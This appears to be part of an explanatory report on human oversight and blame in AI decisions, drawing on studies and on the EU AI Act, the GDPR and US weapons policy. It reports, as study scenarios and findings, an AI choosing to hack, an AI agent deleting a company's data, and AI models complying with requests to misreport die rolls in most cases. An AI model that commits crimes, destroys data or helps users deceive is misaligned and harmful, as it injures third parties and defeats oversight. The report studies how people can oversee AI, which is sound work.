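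Participants blamed a person more than an AI for the same choice. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. The person's blame rating was about 94, compared with 74 for the AI.

Blame also depended on how the story described the software. In one version, a language model planned the steps and a separate tool carried them out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the tool received more blame than the model (79 versus 70), and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Mentioning a developer who had skipped the security tests also lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. A company that describes its product as a team of agents might therefore make its customers look less blameworthy without reducing their control.

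These results seem to conflict with the car studies, in which people received more blame than machines. This is probably because the backup driver had a duty to watch, whereas the user in the main version of the hacking story had only given a harmless instruction. An ambulance dispatcher also has a duty to watch, so the car studies are the better guide for dispatch. Neither pattern is universal. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. They also cite a 2025 healthcare study in which judgements of people and AI were similar, and a farming study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision.

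### What happens to the AI's share in court

An AI system can't pay damages, so the law has to place any liability on a person or a company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how jurors might reassign the fault they would otherwise assign to the AI. They gave 199 Americans two cases each, from a set that included an AI agent deleting a company's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

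In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants then moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim rather than all of it to the company. One might have expected the company to take on the full share, as an employer answers for an employee's negligence.

The 73% figure may overstate the problem. A juror might first assign 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the juror then removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim gets about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. This answer counts towards the 73%, although the juror's view of the three parties' relative fault has not changed. Measured against proportional shares, fault shifted from the company to the victim or user in 27% of answers. Some of these jurors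 may also have simply changed their minds the second time.

The shift can still be expensive for the victim. One participant who started with the figures above raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. In many American states, a victim's compensation is reduced in proportion to their fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the payment would drop from $90,000 to $75,000. In a few places, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

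Lawmakers can prevent this by deciding in advance who pays. Nguyen and colleagues report that the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a victim will not have to prove the maker was negligent. No American state has adopted strict liability for AI. In discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

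None of these rules depends on whether the dispatcher felt responsible, but the feeling still matters because people who don't feel responsible for a plan may put less effort into checking it.

### How responsible do the choosers feel?

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or blocked the ones it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

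People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt as responsible as those with six. Participants did not hold the system's developer more responsible when they had less choice.

Offering a person a single option to take or reject is essentially asking for approval, so the result is some evidence for the moral buffer. It also suggests that a dispatcher who picks between two plans will feel more responsible than one who approves a recommendation. By the ResQu measure, cutting six equally likely actions to two would remove over half of the person's influence, but participants did not seem to feel the loss.

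People with several useless options felt more responsible for the last crash than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which keep people feeling responsible without letting them improve the outcome. One example would be a second route that no dispatcher would take.

The restriction also improved decisions only when the AI left a single action. People given two options kept their sense of responsibility but were no more accurate than people given six. In every emergency except the last, which had no right action, the AI left the right action available. With a less reliable AI, the single-option group would have lost the gain in accuracy as well as the sense of responsibility.

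### Delegation and dishonesty

People who let a machine choose the strategy may also be more willing to profit from a dishonest strategy. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so someone who saw a 2 and reported a 6 gained four extra cents.

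The 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls in one of four ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or always 6 | About 50% |
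| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write an instruction such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, they only had to ask for more profit, and the machine worked out which rolls to change. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial lets people benefit from a lie without specifying it, which makes it easier for them to keep seeing themselves as honest.

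The first study's results can't be due to dishonest people being keener to delegate, because the researchers assigned the methods at random. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as honest with each method as people in the first study.

Participants also seem to have understood what the machine would do. A separate group correctly predicted the usual effect of each set of example data, and the results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to profit.

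The format of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. The dial had seven settings, and only one counted as honest. Somebody who set it at random would have a 14% chance of being honest, close to the actual result. With three sets of example data the chance would be 33%, and with explicit rules it would be practically zero. A participant who picked a setting near the accurate end may have seen it as a reasonable compromise. The researchers got the same pattern when they measured how far reports exceeded the real rolls, but a mild setting would inflate the reports too. It is safer to conclude that few people turned down the extra profit altogether than that 85% set out to cheat.

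How participants had to instruct the agent mattered more than whether it was a machine. To test whether people are less honest with machines, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two agents. In a further experiment on reporting income for tax, people asked machines to declare 83% of it and human agents 85%.

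That experiment also raises a problem for the researchers' explanation, because written instructions can be as vague as a dial. Anyone could have typed "make me as much money as possible", yet people were about as honest in writing as they were with explicit rules. Vagueness alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the cheating. Having to put a request into words may make people think about what they are asking for, while a dial that offers profit as a setting may make choosing it look acceptable. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the reason people cheated more remains an inference.

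Leaving the details to somebody else can weaken responsibility even when no computer is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people could choose a human agent to divide money with a stranger. They tended to pick the agents who gave away the least, and donations fell. But in the paper's own game, where members of a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish, and it may help when a plan fixed in advance keeps everyone to their share.

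Human agents refused dishonest instructions more often than the machines did. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, people followed them about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, three AI models from 2023 and 2024 complied 98% of the time and a fourth 79%. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced compliance most. Newer models may refuse more often, but the comparison shows that an organisation could lose a safeguard against dishonesty by replacing a subordinate who objects with software that does not.

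Few ambulance managers would order crews to abandon the outlying villages. But a manager who tells software to minimise the average response time could get the same result without ever seeing the strategy, because most calls come from the city. If the hacking experiment is a guide, observers would be more lenient with this manager than with one who gave the order. Nobody has tested whether they would stay lenient if they learned that the manager had expected this result and preferred not to look.

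### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services, so the ambulance software would very probably be covered. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the ambulance service must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

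Article 14 therefore requires that a person can intervene, but it does not generally require a person to choose the plan or approve it first. A system that acts unless the dispatcher objects could comply, as long as the dispatcher has a real chance to object. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border work. Cummings gives a reason to be cautious about this safeguard. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, so each checker may rely on the other.

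The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a typical case. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention,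 give their side and contest the result.

Outside these exceptions, Article 22 requires more than Article 14, because a human must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. That person may approve a computer's proposal, but European data protection authorities say that the approval can't be a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human only has to intervene afterwards, on request.

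In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made formal approval a weaker defence. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By similar reasoning, the law might still treat a system as automated when a dispatcher approves nearly all its recommendations.

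Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the organisation what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital or lender can't answer well if the employee who approved the decision never knew the reasons for it.

### Weapons and meaningful human control

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set one level for every weapon.

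The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. It allows both, but most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect bases and ships from fast or massed attacks, are exempt from this review. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description closely.

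| Rule | What a person must do |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to intervene. Two people must confirm most biometric matches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in significant decisions, or intervene on request under some exceptions |
| Directive 3000.09 | Use "appropriate" judgement. Select each target or target group only for semi-autonomous weapons |

So the directive does not require a person to choose or approve each target of an autonomous weapon. People still choose the strategy in the sense that they decide whether, where and for how long to use the weapon, but the computer's selection of targets may determine who is killed.

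Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. In 2015, over 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, according to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines meaningful human control as an arrangement in which people make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. People must have enough time, information and situation awareness to make these decisions. If they don't, van Diggelen and colleagues warn, they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for outcomes they had little control over.

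In their example from Afghanistan, Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The American soldiers' possible strategies are to destroy the building, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each strategy puts different people at risk, and the laws of war do not settle which is right. Under this definition, a person has to choose.

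But they don't have to choose in the middle of the fight. A commander could decide in advance that nobody may shell an occupied building, and a machine could apply the rule. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. Deciding early gives people time to think but less information about the actual situation, so the researchers recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand and leaving room for last-minute changes. The line between applying a person's decision and making a new one can be unclear. A torpedo that hits the ship a crew selected is only carrying out the crew's decision, but an uncrewed boat told to attack anything it classifies as a threat has much more freedom to interpret its orders.

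Taken literally, the definition is too strict to be useful, because it rules out any autonomous behaviour by the machine that influences the outcome of a moral decision. A ranked list of plans influences the outcome, as Rovira and colleagues showed in their battlefield experiment, and so does the choice of which plans to list. A commander who wanted to meet this standard could hardly use planning software.

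Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that software can contain political choices that commanders can't see, so that a commander answers for a judgement somebody else made while building the system. One such choice would be how much risk to civilians a planning tool treats as acceptable. Their remedies include having commanders write down their reasoning and practise challenging the software. This is an opinion article and tests neither remedy.

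### Do oversight rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green objects that these policies assume abilities people often lack. Research had repeatedly found that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. If so, requiring oversight does little to protect the public. Green argues that it may even do harm, because officials can use the promise of human oversight to justify a faulty algorithm and can blame the front-line employee when it fails.

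Green would require a government agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

Later evidence supports the main premise for some kinds of oversight, since most of the paid testers of Claude Code approved a clearly dangerous command. But how strong the objection is depends on what a rule requires people to do.

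Defenders of Article 14 can argue that it requires more than a human presence. The supplier has to make the system understandable, and the employer has to choose competent people and give them authority. Defenders can also cite the article's warning about automation bias, but this is their weakest argument, because the students in the life-support experiment were also warned and many still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

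Making people answer for how they decide may work better than warning them. Cummings describes a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which participants in computerised flight trials had to justify their strategies and results. They missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong recommendations and did better overall. This suggests that requiring people to explain their decisions could improve oversight more than requiring them to approve recommendations. But this was a laboratory study, and a dispatcher who has to justify hundreds of approvals may start pasting in the same explanation each time.

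Accuracy is only one purpose of human involvement. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that lawmakers may want a person there to protect the dignity of those affected or to answer for the result, and urge them to say which role they intend. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, say that people should keep making the critical decisions however capable the AI becomes. Someone who takes this view could accept a few more errors to keep people in charge. But a person who has no time to think does little to protect anyone's dignity, and can answer for the result only by taking the blame.

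Green's objection applies less to the GDPR's right to human intervention than to a live veto. An employee who reviews a contested loan has one case to consider, more than sixty seconds, and an account from the applicant that the computer never had. People can improve on a computer's decision under these conditions. The weakness is that the person affected has to request the review, which a patient in a stationary ambulance can't do.

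Directive 3000.09 partly follows Green's approach, since it relies heavily on testing and senior review before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. But the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the public has no vote. The reviewers also judge the weapon before anyone has used it in war, so they could miss a mismatch with real conditions like the one Patriot crews faced in Iraq.

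Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. Before the duties begin in December 2027, the ambulance service could measure what share its dispatchers catch by mixing a few plausible but bad plans into training shifts and counting how many they stop.
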